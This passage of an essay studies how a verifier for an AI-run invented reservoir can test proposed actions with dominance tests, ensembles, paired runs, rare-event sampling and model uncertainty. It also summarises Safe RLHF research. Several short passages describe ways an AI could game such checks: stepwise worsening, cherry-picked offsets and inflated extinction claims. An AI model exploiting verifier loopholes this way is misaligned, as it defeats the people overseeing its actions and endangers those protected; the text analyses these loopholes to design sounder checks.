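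The more robust rule limits both the parts and the whole. An action has to meet every limit on the list, so adding an entry can never turn a fail into a pass. Splitting or merging entries can help an action pass only if the new entries replace the old ones. If the list keeps "dam failure" with its original limit, high water fails whatever else people add. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* has a similar structure, with one threshold for each answer and another for the whole deployment.

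But extra entries can block improvements. If reinforcing one section of the dam slightly raised the pressure on the next, a no-increase rule for each section would forbid the work even if it made the whole dam much safer. It therefore seems best to give two harms separate limits only if a fall in one shouldn't be allowed to offset a rise in the other. Breaches at neighbouring sections can share a limit because they would drown the same people, but they probably shouldn't if one of the sections stood above a different village.

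## Can a dominance test avoid choosing weights?

At the invented reservoir, high water reduces total harm if a dam failure counts for less than 50 blackouts and increases it if a failure counts for more. People who can't agree on the exact ratio might still agree on whether it is above or below 50. A dominance test relies on this kind of agreement instead of a single set of weights. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every comparison in a stated class and better on some.

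### Four tests, from strictest to weakest

The strictest test compares the events one at a time. An action with risk vector p dominates a baseline with risk vector b if

pᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every event i

and at least one probability is lower. Etessami and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to define the Pareto curve. High water fails because it doubles the probability of dam failure. The present level doesn't dominate high water either, because it leads to more blackouts.

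First-order stochastic dominance compares total deaths, whichever event causes them. If D is the number of deaths in a year under the action and B is the number under the baseline, the test requires

P(D > x) ≤ P(B > x) for every number x

with a strict inequality for at least one x.

| Invented reservoir: chance of more than x deaths in a year | Present level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 299 | 1.01% | 0.52% |
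| x from 300 to 9,999 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| x of 10,000 or more | 0 | 0 |

High water is better below 300 deaths and worse from there to 10,000. The two curves cross, so neither option dominates.

A list of simulated years gives the same result. Suppose each event occurs exactly as often as its probability implies over 10,000 years, and we rank the years under each plan from most deaths to fewest. First-order dominance requires the action to have no more deaths than the baseline at any rank. The deadliest year is a dam failure under both plans. The second-deadliest is another dam failure under high water but a blackout at the present level, so high water is worse by 9,700 deaths at that rank. At ranks 53 to 101, the present level has 49 blackouts and high water has no disasters, so high water is better by 14,700 deaths. High water saves 5,000 lives overall, but under this test gains at some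 ranks can't offset a loss at another.

The ranking ignores whether two years had the same weather. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, uses two tickets for a coin toss to explain why this is reasonable. One pays $1 for heads and the other pays $2 for tails. The second ticket dominates because it gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2, even though it pays nothing for heads. Tarsney reports that hardly any decision theorist would defend choosing a dominated option.

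Second-order dominance is easier to satisfy. For losses, it compares the expected number of deaths in excess of each threshold:

E[max(D − x, 0)] ≤ E[max(B − x, 0)] for every x

At a threshold of zero, the excess is the expected number of deaths, which is 3.5 with high water and 4.0 at the present level. At a threshold of 300, only dam failures contribute, and the excess is 1.94 with high water and 0.97 at the present level. The curves cross at a threshold of about 102 deaths, so again neither option dominates. An equivalent test compares average deaths over the worst share of years, for every possible share, and high water fails it for the worst 0.1% of years.

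The weakest test requires agreement only over a stated set W of severity weights:

w₁(p₁ − b₁) + … + wₖ(pₖ − bₖ) ≤ 0 for every set of weights in W

With two events, only the ratio of the weights matters. If everybody thinks a dam failure is between 20 and 45 times as bad as a blackout, high water dominates the present level. If the range is 60 to 100, the present level dominates. If it is 20 to 70, neither option dominates. The verifier only has to check the two ends of the range, because the weighted sum is linear in the weights.

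The first three tests also correspond to ranges of this ratio, at least when the two disasters never coincide. First-order dominance covers every way of scoring harm in which more deaths are never better, so a dam failure counts at least as much as one blackout. Second-order dominance also requires each further death in a year to count at least as much as the one before, so a dam failure counts at least as much as 33 blackouts.

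| Test | Blackouts that one dam failure may count for | Does high water dominate the present level? |
|---|---|---|
| Event by event | Any number | No |
| First-order | 1 or more | No |
| Second-order | 33 or more | No |
| Stated range, 20 to 45 | 20 to 45 | Yes |
| Net bound weighted by deaths | 33 exactly | Not a dominance test, but high water passes |

A dominance test therefore still requires a choice about weights, because someone has to choose a range of ratios instead of a single ratio. At the reservoir, the result depends on whether that range includes 50, so someone who wanted high water approved could argue for an upper limit of 49.

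### Which offsets dominance allows

The tests differ more clearly on other plans. Suppose engineers lowered the water instead of raising it, which would halve the chance of dam failure but cause more blackouts. They could also add backup generators, which would prevent most of the extra blackouts. The table compares these invented plans and the larger spillway described earlier with keeping the present water level.

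| Invented plan | Dam failures per 10,000 years | Blackouts per 10,000 years | Expected deaths a year | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High water, larger spillway | 0.5 | 50 | 2.0 | All three |
| Low water, generators | 0.5 | 100.5 | 3.5 | First- and second-order |
| Low water alone | 0.5 | 110 | 3.8 | Second-order |
| High water | 2 | 50 | 3.5 | None |

Under first- and second-order dominance, a fall in the chance of a large disaster can offset a rise in the chance of a smaller one, but not the reverse. As a result, low water passes the second-order test with 3.8 expected deaths, but high water fails it with 3.5.

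This asymmetry seems sensible for a safety specification, but it means that a plan fails all three tests if it increases the probability of the deadliest outcome at all. The plan with the larger spillway would fail them if it also carried a 1 in 1 billion chance of a new kind of accident that killed 10,001 people, even though it would halve both of today's risks. A lottery that chose high water with a probability of 1 in 100 wouldn't help, because it would shrink every difference in the comparison to 1/100 of its size without changing its sign.

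### When neither option dominates

Tarsney proposes that a rational person may choose any option that no alternative dominates. He relies on uncertainty about the rest of the world to rule out reckless choices, but a verifier that counts only deaths from the reservoir doesn't have that protection. It would approve a plan that ended blackouts but let the chance of dam failure rise to 1% a year. The present level doesn't dominate that plan at first order, because the plan slightly lowers the chance that anyone dies. A merged list of events can also allow such a plan.

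Treating the lack of a verdict as permission also lets an AI make things worse in steps. It could first switch to high water, which the present level doesn't dominate. From there it could switch to a plan that high water doesn't dominate, with a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of dam failure and a 1 in 100 chance of a blackout. The dam would then be more likely to fail than at the start, and a blackout would be just as likely.

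A specification should therefore allow an action only if the action dominates the baseline. The verifier can refuse any other action, and refusing is enough when nothing happens without approval. But someone has to operate a dam every day, so a dam's specification must also define what the controller does after a refusal.

The controller could keep to the baseline, which at the reservoir means holding the water at its present level. This doesn't work if the baseline is no longer possible, for example because a gate has jammed. It also favours whichever arrangement came first, as any comparison with present practice does.

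The verifier could also refer the case to people and let them decide the trade. The test makes their task easier because they only need to judge whether a dam failure is worse than 50 blackouts, not how bad it is. But referral takes time, and reviewers who see hundreds of cases may stop reading them carefully.

It is probably best to keep the baseline while people decide, and to have them agree in advance on a range of weights for emergencies. If a flood is coming and no action is best under every weight in that range, the controller still needs a fixed instruction, such as protecting the dam first.

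### Searching for a plan that dominates

A designer can also build a dominance test into the search for a plan. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2003) studied problems in which someone maximises a benefit while requiring the outcome to dominate a benchmark at second order. For example, an investor might maximise the expected return on a portfolio that has to dominate a market index. At the reservoir, the benefit could be stored energy and the benchmark could be the present water level.

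The condition covers infinitely many thresholds, but if the benchmark has only a few possible death tolls, it is enough to check those. Between two neighbouring tolls, the benchmark's expected excess is a straight line. The plan's expected excess is either straight or curves upwards, so it can't rise above that line if it is no higher at both ends. The thresholds to check at the reservoir are 0, 300 and 10,000. The last is trivial if nothing can kill more than 10,000 people, and the other two give

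10,000p₁ + 300p₂ ≤ 4.0 and 9,700p₁ ≤ 0.97

The first inequality is the net bound, and the second caps the probability of dam failure at 1 in 10,000. Both are linear, so the linear program for several separate limits can handle them too.

Dentcheva and Ruszczyński also showed that, under technical conditions, the best plan under a dominance constraint is the one that someone with a particular attitude to risk would choose without the constraint. The calculation finds both the plan and that attitude. The designer therefore doesn't have to supply exact weights, but the solution still implies some, which people can inspect afterwards.

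These tests all add up the deaths in a year before comparing plans. Multivariate versions list harms separately for each simulated year, with one entry for deaths in the valley and another for deaths in the city, for example. In a common version, the weighted total under the plan must dominate the weighted total under the benchmark for every set of weights in a stated collection. If the collection includes a weight of one for the valley and zero for the city, the plan must not make the valley worse off, so high water fails. High water passes at second order only for weights that count a death in the city as at least 33 deaths in the valley.

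A multivariate test can also detect disasters that happen together. Suppose two plans had the same probability of each disaster, and so identical risk vectors, but under one of them a dam failure always caused a blackout in the same year. That plan would have more years with 10,300 deaths, so it would fail the second-order test against the other.

### Dominance as a constraint on a language model

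Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used a dominance constraint to train language models in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using people's judgements of which of two responses is better. An existing variant, Safe RLHF, trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on separate judgements of harmfulness. It then trains the language model to increase reward while keeping the average cost of its responses below a limit.

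Chittepu and colleagues replaced the limit on average cost with a comparison between two distributions of cost. Their baseline, the reference policy, is the language model as it was before this stage of training. The method samples responses from both versions, scores them with the cost model and ranks the scores. If Q(q) is the cost that a share q of responses don't exceed, the constraint is

∫₀¹ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

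The integral averages the gaps between the two versions over all ranks, counting a gap as zero wherever the new version is worse. To train against this constraint, the method treats the integral as an optimal transport problem, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty for moving probability. The training algorithm uses a smoothed form of this problem to calculate how a small change in each cost would change the total, and adjusts the model accordingly.

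The constraint encourages dominance but doesn't guarantee it, because it puts no limit on the gaps where the new version is worse. High water at the reservoir would satisfy it for any κ up to 1.47 deaths a year, the average of its favourable gaps, even though its unfavourable gaps average 0.97. The paper guarantees only that risk falls by at least κ minus the average unfavourable gap, so a reduction of the full κ is certain only if there are no unfavourable gaps. Chittepu and colleagues say that these gaps typically approach zero towards the end of training.

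They also tried weighting some ranks more than others. With equal weights, the net gap between the two versions is the difference in average cost. Other weightings emphasize the most harmful responses, and one counts only the worst 10%.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with three training runs for each method. The reward and cost models came from BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmfulness. The reference policy's average cost was about zero, so the researchers set κ to 10 and Safe RLHF's limit to −10 to make the methods comparable. They used the cost model to evaluate responses to test prompts from BeaverTails. For a second comparison, they used GPT-4o-mini to evaluate responses to HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests not used in training.

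| Training method | Safe responses on BeaverTails | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | More harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| Dominance, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Dominance, ranks near the 90th percentile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Dominance, linear weights | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Dominance, Wang weights | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
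| Dominance, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Dominance, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Dominance, worst 10% only | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |

The remaining HarmBench comparisons were ties. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that their method makes responses more harmless than Safe RLHF does, but the version with equal weights did no better on either test. The improvement seems to come from the extra weight on the worst responses, not from comparing whole distributions. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The win rate of the version trained on the worst 10%, for example, had a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points.

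With that version's weights, the worst responses had a lower average cost than Safe RLHF's worst responses, but the average cost over all responses was higher. The reward model also preferred responses from this version, the version with linear weights and the one that focused on the 90th percentile less often than Safe RLHF's. The other versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. The main results give only net differences in cost, so they don't show whether any of the trained models dominated the reference policy.

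Even perfect dominance would allow a reduction in one harm to offset an increase in another, because the cost model gives each response a single score for all kinds of harm. Suppose training made the model less likely to help with weapons and more likely to reveal private data. If the cost model scored privacy leaks as less harmful than help with weapons, the new distribution of costs could dominate the old one even though the risk to privacy rose. The weights between harms are implicit in the cost model, which learned them from people's comparisons.

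### How background risk changes the result

Enough independent risk can turn a higher average payoff into first-order dominance, which looks much harder to achieve. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018) proves that if one gamble has a higher average payoff than another, there is always an independent random quantity that, when added to both, gives the first gamble first-order dominance over the second. No such quantity can make the gamble with the lower average dominate.

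In the reservoir example, the high-water curve is lower by 0.0049 up to 300 deaths and higher by 0.0001 from there to 10,000. The area between the curves is 1.47 in the first part and 0.97 in the second. Adding unrelated deaths from elsewhere turns the gap at each threshold into an average of the original gaps. If those deaths are spread widely and evenly enough, every average counts the gaps from both parts almost equally. Because the first area is larger, the high-water curve is then lower at every threshold, so high water dominates.

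The background risk needn't be enormous. For a bet that pays $12 or loses $10 with equal probability, Pomatto and colleagues constructed a background risk with a standard deviation of $3,525 that makes taking the bet dominate refusing it. They compare this with ordinary risks such as unemployment or changes in house prices.

For the reservoir, suppose deaths from all other causes follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that shrink exponentially. High water then dominates if the 95% range extends at least 38,000 deaths on either side of the average. A single distribution that works for any two options with the same range of deaths and the same difference in averages as the reservoir's would need a far larger spread. The general construction by Pomatto and colleagues gives a standard deviation of about 1.3 billion deaths.

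Whether high water dominates depends on the tails of the distribution of deaths from other causes, as well as its spread. The tails matter because total deaths exceed a very high threshold only if deaths from other causes are already extreme. If the distribution is a bell curve, high water can't dominate, however wide the curve is. A dam failure's 10,000 deaths raise the chance of crossing a high threshold more than a blackout's 300 do, and under a bell curve the ratio between these two effects keeps growing as the threshold rises. Beyond some threshold, the extra dam failure outweighs the 50 prevented blackouts. With exponential tails, the ratio stops growing, so if the distribution is wide enough, preventing the blackouts can outweigh the extra dam failure at every threshold.

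Tarsney found the same effect independently and uses it to defend dominance as a complete theory of rational choice. In one example, an action has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance p of saving two lives, so it saves lives on average if p is above 25%. If the background follows a Laplace distribution with 95% of its probability within 500 lives of its average, the action dominates doing nothing once p exceeds about 25.2%, so dominance with background risk is almost the same here as comparing averages.

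### Does chaotic background harm meet the conditions?

The theorem requires the background harm to be independent of the action. Chaos does not rule this out, because an action can change which distant storms occur without changing the distribution of background deaths.

The background harm must also be independent of what happens at the reservoir, but nearby harm isn't. A heatwave that causes a blackout also kills people whose power stays on. The verifier could count those deaths as part of the outcome at the reservoir and treat only unrelated harm, such as earthquakes on another continent, as background.

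Chaos makes individual road accidents unpredictable, but it doesn't produce thick tails. The total of many small, independent accidents roughly follows a bell curve, whose tails are too thin. Wars and pandemics are more plausible sources of thick tails, because a few have killed tens of millions of people. Uncertainty about such catastrophes could easily exceed the 38,000 deaths needed in the example.

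Even so, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to deaths in a single year. It generally requires a background with no upper limit, but deaths can't exceed the number of people alive. Near that limit, deaths from separate causes also can't simply be added together, since a dam failure can't kill people who have already died. Tarsney instead measures the total value of the resulting world, and argues that anyone who cares about this total can't avoid being uncertain enough for his results to hold.

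If a verifier included this background, the first-order test could approve high water for the same reason a net bound weighted by deaths would, and the valley would lose its protection. Someone who wanted that result could get it by counting deaths across the world instead of deaths from the reservoir. The argument has force for people who care only about total deaths, but much less for someone who thinks a flood that destroys a whole community is worse than the same number of scattered deaths, because deaths on another continent don't make the flood any less bad. A specification meant to protect particular people should probably leave out unrelated deaths.

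Pomatto and colleagues also prove a result that supports the net bound more directly. Suppose we score every gamble in lives so that a certain loss of one life scores one, a dominated gamble never scores better than the gamble that dominates it, and the scores of independent gambles add up. The only score that meets these conditions is the expected number of lives lost. Adding up is useful because it lets a verifier assess 1,000 unconnected reservoirs one at a time. A specification that gives extra weight to large disasters has to give up that property or score each disaster separately instead of scoring total deaths.

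Dominance with background risk still differs from a net bound when an action relies on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. In another of Tarsney's examples, an action has a 50% chance of causing one death and a chance p of saving 2,000 lives. It saves lives on average if p is above 0.025%, but with the same background as before, it dominates doing nothing only if p is above 0.3%. If the chance of success is small enough, the action doesn't dominate doing nothing, however large the benefit.

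This protects against the exaggerated claims about extinction that can overwhelm a net bound. Under a net bound, a claimed fall of 1 in 800,000 in the chance of extinction was enough to offset 10,000 deaths. Suppose the verifier instead used first-order dominance, and the middle half of its distribution for background deaths spanned 1 billion. By Tarsney's formula, an action certain to kill 10,000 people could dominate only if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least about 1 in 200,000, no matter how many future lives the AI claimed were at stake.

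## Can an ensemble show that an offset is real?

So far, every probability at the invented reservoir has been exact, but a verifier that runs an ensemble has only counts, such as 47 blackouts in 4,700 simulated years, and must infer the probabilities from them. High water is a hard case because its benefit involves a fairly common event and its harm involves a very rare one.

### How many runs a comparison takes

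Suppose the verifier simulates n independent years under each option and counts the years in which an event occurs. Let p₀ be the event's true probability at the present water level and p₁ its probability with high water. The difference between the two observed frequencies varies from one ensemble to the next, with a standard error of

√([p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n)

By convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To find a real difference in 80% of ensembles, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Solving for n gives

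n = 2.80² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The same formula works for expected deaths if the variance of yearly deaths replaces each p(1 − p).

| Question about the invented reservoir | Runs needed per option |
|---|---|
| Does high water reduce blackouts? | 4,700 |
| Does high water increase dam failures? | 235,000 |
| Does high water reduce expected deaths? | 980,000 |

An ensemble of 4,700 runs per option will therefore usually detect the benefit but miss the harm. On average, the runs at the present level include half a dam failure, and those with high water include about one. In 54% of such ensembles, there are no more dam failures with high water than at the present level.

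The net question takes the most runs, because dam failures cause most of the variation in yearly deaths and the difference to detect is only half a death a year. In an ensemble of 4,700 years, one dam failure adds 2.1 deaths a year to the estimate, more than the 1.5 that high water saves by preventing blackouts. If the verifier simply compares the two estimated totals, the net bound works little better than chance, because high water passes when its runs happen to contain no more dam failures than the others and usually fails when they contain more.

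A per-event bound can do worse if the verifier approves an action unless it finds a significant rise in risk. With an ensemble of 4,700 runs, the verifier would detect the doubled risk of dam failure about 1 time in 100. Fewer runs would make approval even more likely, so a developer who wanted approval would do best to run no simulations.

The proposer should therefore have to show that the limit holds. If n runs contain no dam failures, we can be 95% confident that the yearly probability of failure is below about 3/n. With 4,700 runs, that is 6.4 in 10,000. If the limit is 1.5 in 10,000, keeping the water high would fail the test even if the dam survived every run. In a net bound, the verifier should count only the part of an offset that the runs establish, and should count against the action any rise in risk that the runs can't rule out.

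Meeting this burden of proof takes a lot of computation. The present water level meets the ceiling of 1.5 in 10,000, but a verifier needs about 330,000 runs for an 80% chance of showing that it does. It needs about 1.2 billion runs per option to show that an action with no effect on the dam adds at most 1 in 1 million to the risk. No finite number of independent runs can prove that the increase is exactly zero. Without methods that need less computation, a verifier would refuse many harmless actions.

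### Pairing the runs

One such method gives both options the same random inputs, so that each simulated year with high water has a partner with the same storms and heatwaves. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein explain the saving in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026). With M pairs of outcomes Y₀ and Y₁, the variance of the estimated difference is

[Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)] / M

A larger covariance between the partners' outcomes makes the error smaller. In the best case at the reservoir, every flood that breaks the dam at the present water level also breaks it at the high level. Only the additional failures then contribute to the variance, and detecting the doubling takes about 78,000 pairs.

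Pairing reduces the number of runs needed far more when the action has little or no effect. If 3 million pairs contain no dam failure that occurs only with the action, the verifier can conclude that the action adds less than 1 in 1 million to the risk. Reaching the same conclusion with independent runs would take 1.2 billion runs.

Starting both simulations from the same random seed doesn't guarantee that they are properly paired. A random number generator produces a fixed sequence, and the program takes the next number whenever something random happens. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a useless vaccine in a simulated epidemic. The program draws one extra number to check whether the vaccine worked, so every later event gets a different number from the one it had without the vaccine, and the two epidemics diverge. Calculating each random number from the seed and the identity of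 the event fixes this, because "person A meets person B on Tuesday" then gets the same number in both runs.

That doesn't help if the simulation calculates the weather from physics that the action can disturb. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) describes two runs of GraphCast, an AI weather model, that started from almost identical states. From the third day, the difference between them doubled about once a day until it levelled off. At that rate, a difference grows a thousandfold in ten days. High-resolution physics models amplify tiny differences even faster at first.

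In a year-long simulation, the pairs would therefore match for a few weeks at most. After that, the covariance is close to zero, and the comparison contains the random variation of both runs, which *Climate simulations for 1880-2003 with GISS modelE* calls "double noise". The runs separate because the atmosphere doesn't keep pulling nearby states towards each other, which *Transient subtraction* (2024) explains is necessary for runs with the same random inputs to stay together.

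One could also mistake the divergence for an effect. Ancell warns in *The Effects of Numerical Noise on Perturbation Experiments* that a small change to a weather simulation can introduce numerical noise into physically unconnected variables, and that this noise can grow rapidly.

At the reservoir, engineers could avoid most of this by generating the weather first and using the same years of rain and heat for both options. The pairs would then stay matched, since the water level hardly affects the weather. But this method assumes that the water level has no effect on the weather, so the verifier couldn't detect one.

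### Making the rare event common

Dam failures are just as rare in paired runs. With N ordinary runs and an event of probability p, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(Np), so estimating a 1 in 10,000 risk to within 10% takes a million runs. *Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models* (Ragone, Wouters and Bouchet, 2017) addresses this problem with importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution in which the event is common, then corrects for the change. A loaded die, for example, might show a six half the time instead of one time in six. If we count each six as a third of a six, the estimated frequency of sixes is still right on average.

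The algorithm selects among runs as they develop, because a climate model can't be loaded like a die. It starts several hundred simulations and stops them at regular intervals to score each one by how warm Europe has been since the last stop. It deletes low-scoring runs, copies high-scoring ones and disturbs the copies slightly so that they diverge. Because the algorithm records how strongly it has favoured each run, it can recover the original probabilities.

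An ordinary simulation of 1,000 years contained only one 90-day period in which Europe was more than 2°C warmer than normal. The algorithm produced several hundred such periods with a fraction of the computation. With about 1,000 simulated years, it estimated the frequency of heatwaves that occur once in a million years or less often.

The method depends on a score that predicts the event. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (2025), Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues tested it on week-long heatwaves in France and the American Midwest, where the current temperature poorly predicts the temperature weeks later. When the algorithm used current temperature as the score, the estimated intensity stopped rising for events rarer than about once a century, which falsely suggested that worse heatwaves were impossible. If the verifier made the same mistake at the reservoir,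 it would report that the dam cannot fail.

Lancelin and colleagues instead used an AI weather model to forecast where each run was heading, and copied the most promising ones. With 400 runs, they matched the results of 50,000 ordinary runs for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years. But when they generated 50,000 runs with the AI model alone, the frequencies were wrong even for events that happen about once a decade. The AI model was good enough to choose which runs to copy, but the frequencies had to come from the physics model. They also made the comparison with a simplified climate model, and did not test how well it represents real extremes.

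A score that finds heatwaves won't find floods, so each kind of harm needs its own search. A developer who searched carefully for blackouts but ran ordinary simulations for the dam would again measure the benefit much better than the harm.

### Very large weather ensembles

AI weather models are fast enough to produce much larger ensembles than conventional systems, which use up to 100 runs (*Huge Ensembles Part I*, 2024). *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (Risser, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,424 runs for each day of that summer. Each run simulated 15 days and took about a minute to compute. In a conventional ensemble of 50 runs, 5.8% of the observed heat extremes fell outside the range of the simulations, compared with 0.6% in the large ensemble.

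They also tested a common shortcut, fitting an extreme-value distribution to a small ensemble and extrapolating. They used 58 of their runs to estimate the temperature that only 1 run in 1,000 should exceed, then compared the estimate with the full ensemble. The estimate was about 0.25°C too cool on average, but 4°C too cool in some places. Its 95% uncertainty intervals contained the full ensemble's value in only 91.7% of places, although the statistical checks had shown a good fit.

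Even 7,424 independent years would contain fewer than one dam failure on average at the invented reservoir's present water level. These runs all start from the observed weather of 2023, so they aren't independent years. They show how hot that summer could have become, not how often such a summer occurs. Risser and colleagues say that estimating frequencies would take more starting dates and longer runs.

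Good average accuracy doesn't guarantee good forecasts of extremes. *TailWeather* (2026) reports that AI models with small temperature errors can still be poor at detecting heatwaves. Two other 2026 studies compared AI ensembles with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on record-breaking weather in 2022.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues found that two AI systems, forecasting three days ahead, predicted record heat about as often as it occurred. Records occurred 0.94 to 0.97 times as often as the AI systems forecast, but 1.48 times as often as ECMWF's ensemble forecast. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every run in ECMWF's ensemble, while 9% to 21% were hotter than every run in the AI systems' ensembles.

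*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) also examined more extreme heat, more than two standard deviations above the old local record for the calendar month. The standard deviation measures how much that month's highest temperature had varied from year to year. Four AI systems scored better than ECMWF's ensemble two days ahead. They forecast such heat between 0.64 and 2.52 times as often as it occurred, while ECMWF's ensemble forecast it 8.31 times as often. Only 28 observations were this extreme, and some of them probably belonged to the same heatwave. Most of the AI systems' advantage at this threshold came from fewer false alarms rather than better forecasts of those 28 observations.

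One study found that ECMWF's ensemble predicts too few heat records, and the other that it predicts far too many of the most extreme ones. The studies use different thresholds and treat different datasets as the truth. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched from one dataset to the other, the number of new heat records in 2022 fell from 5,129 to 3,514. They also note that a ratio near 1 can hide errors that cancel out, with too many records forecast in some places and too few in others.

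These tests cover forecasts made a few days ahead, for a quantity that thousands of weather stations measure. A yearly probability of dam failure is much harder to check. I expect its error to be larger than the errors in these tests, but a similar test of a dam model on one dam would take longer than a human lifetime.

### Hundreds of harm events

A realistic list of harm events might have hundreds of entries. Suppose an action affects none of the 200 events on a list, and the verifier tests each for a change at the 5% level. On average, ten will show a statistically significant change, five upwards and five downwards. The verifier might reject the harmless action because of the apparent rises, or an AI might claim the apparent falls as offsets.

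The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 200 tests then uses a level of 0.025%, which keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%. A difference has to reach 3.66 standard errors instead of 1.96 to count as significant. With 235,000 runs per option, the chance of detecting the doubled risk of dam failure drops from 80% to about 19%. Restoring it to 80% takes about 608,000 runs per option.

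The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It ranks the results from most to least significant and compares the result at rank k with a level of 5% × k/200. The verifier finds the largest k at which the result passes, then reports that result and every more significant one. This limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, rather than the chance of reporting any. Wessel and colleagues used it on 420 comparisons with ECMWF's ensemble, and all 420 remained significant, but they had many real differences to find. If dam failure is the only event on the list that becomes more likely, it will usually have to pass at rank 1, where the level is the same 0.025%.

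Both corrections protect the action from false alarms. The verifier doesn't need them if the proposer has to show that every limit holds. An action that breaks a limit then passes only if the test of that limit goes wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other limits there are. But harmless actions are harder to approve, because they have to pass all 200 tests. If the tests are independent and each passes a harmless action 80% of the time, the action has practically no chance of approval. Raising each test's pass rate to 99.9% gives the action an 82% chance of approval, but takes about 3.6 times as many runs.

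An easier remedy for false offsets is for the AI to name the benefit it will claim before the simulations start. The verifier then tests one fall in risk instead of choosing the most impressive of 200.

### When the model is wrong

More runs bring the estimates closer to the model's probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the dam's real chance of failure is f times the simulated one at both water levels. High water then causes f extra deaths a year from dam failure and still prevents 1.5 from blackouts, so the net gain disappears once f reaches 1.5. If the dam model underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of 1.48, the size of ECMWF's error for record heat, the net gain would fall from 0.5 to 0.02 lives a year.

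The margin is smaller if the model is right about the present level but too optimistic about high water. The gain then disappears if the real risk with high water is above 2.5 in 10,000 instead of 2, an error of only 25%. Wang and colleagues warn that planners tend to favour plans whose risk the model underestimates. They add that a model's value as an evaluator depends on how independent it is of the system it evaluates. If the AI planned with the verifier's model, the check would repeat the AI's mistakes.

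A no-increase rule is less sensitive to this kind of error than a ceiling is. High water doubles the chance of dam failure whatever f is, so it always fails the no-increase rule. With a ceiling of 3 in 10,000, high water passes in the simulation but exceeds the ceiling in reality if f is above 1.5.

### Averaging the models or satisfying each one

If several models are plausible, the verifier can average their results or require the action to meet the limit in every model. These two rules lead to different conclusions about high water when applied to the three invented theories of the dam introduced earlier. In the table, high water doubles the risk of failure under each theory and prevents 1.5 deaths a year from blackouts.

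| Invented theory of the dam | Weight | Extra deaths from dam failure | Net change in yearly deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.70 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Worn | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Cracked | 0.05 | 5.5 | +4.0 |
| Weighted average | | 1.0 | −0.5 |

High water meets the limit on average across the theories, but not if the limit must hold under every theory, because it fails under the cracked-dam theory, which has a weight of only 5%. The Bayesian bound that Bengio and colleagues proposed falls between these two tests, since it drops theories with too little weight.

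Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the stricter rule to train controllers, including on real robots. Their method draws M models at random from those consistent with the data and accepts only policies whose expected cost stays below the limit in every one. The idea is that at least one of the sampled models will probably be close to the truth. If each has a probability q of being close enough, the chance that none is close enough is (1 − q)ᴹ. If q is 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 models give a 95% chance that at least one is close enough.

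They found that far fewer worked in practice. But their guarantee requires a known limit on how far the truth can be from the starting model, and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that limit. If none of the models includes a crack in the dam, sampling more of them wouldn't reveal one.

A cautious verifier also has to decide when to add up the harms. Suppose one climate model predicts volatile weather, with more floods and heatwaves, and another predicts steady weather.

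| Invented climate model | Extra deaths from dam failure | Deaths saved from blackouts | Net change in yearly deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile | 1.6 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Steady | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Worst figure from each column | 1.6 | 0.9 | +0.7 |

High water saves half a death a year under both models, so the worst-case total is still a saving. If the verifier instead takes the worst figure for each event and then adds them, it finds a loss of 0.7 deaths a year. In general, the worst case of a sum can't be worse than the sum of the worst cases, and the two are equal only if one model is the worst for every event.

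Adding the worst cases here combines a volatile climate for the dam with a steady one for the city, which is impossible under either model. When one cause drives both risks, the verifier should add up the harms within each model and then take the largest total. But if the uncertainty is about the strength of the dam's concrete and the age of the city's power lines, which are unrelated, any combination is possible and the sum of worst cases is the right figure.

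Separate limits avoid this problem because the verifier never adds the events together. It can use the volatile model for the dam and the steady one for blackouts without contradiction, since each limit must hold on its own.

### What climate scientists already do

Extreme-event attribution is the closest working precedent. After a flood or heatwave, climate scientists estimate how much global warming changed the probability of an event at least that severe. They divide its probability in today's climate by its probability in a climate without the warming. A ratio of 2 means warming doubled the probability, and a ratio of 1/4 means warming cut it to a quarter.

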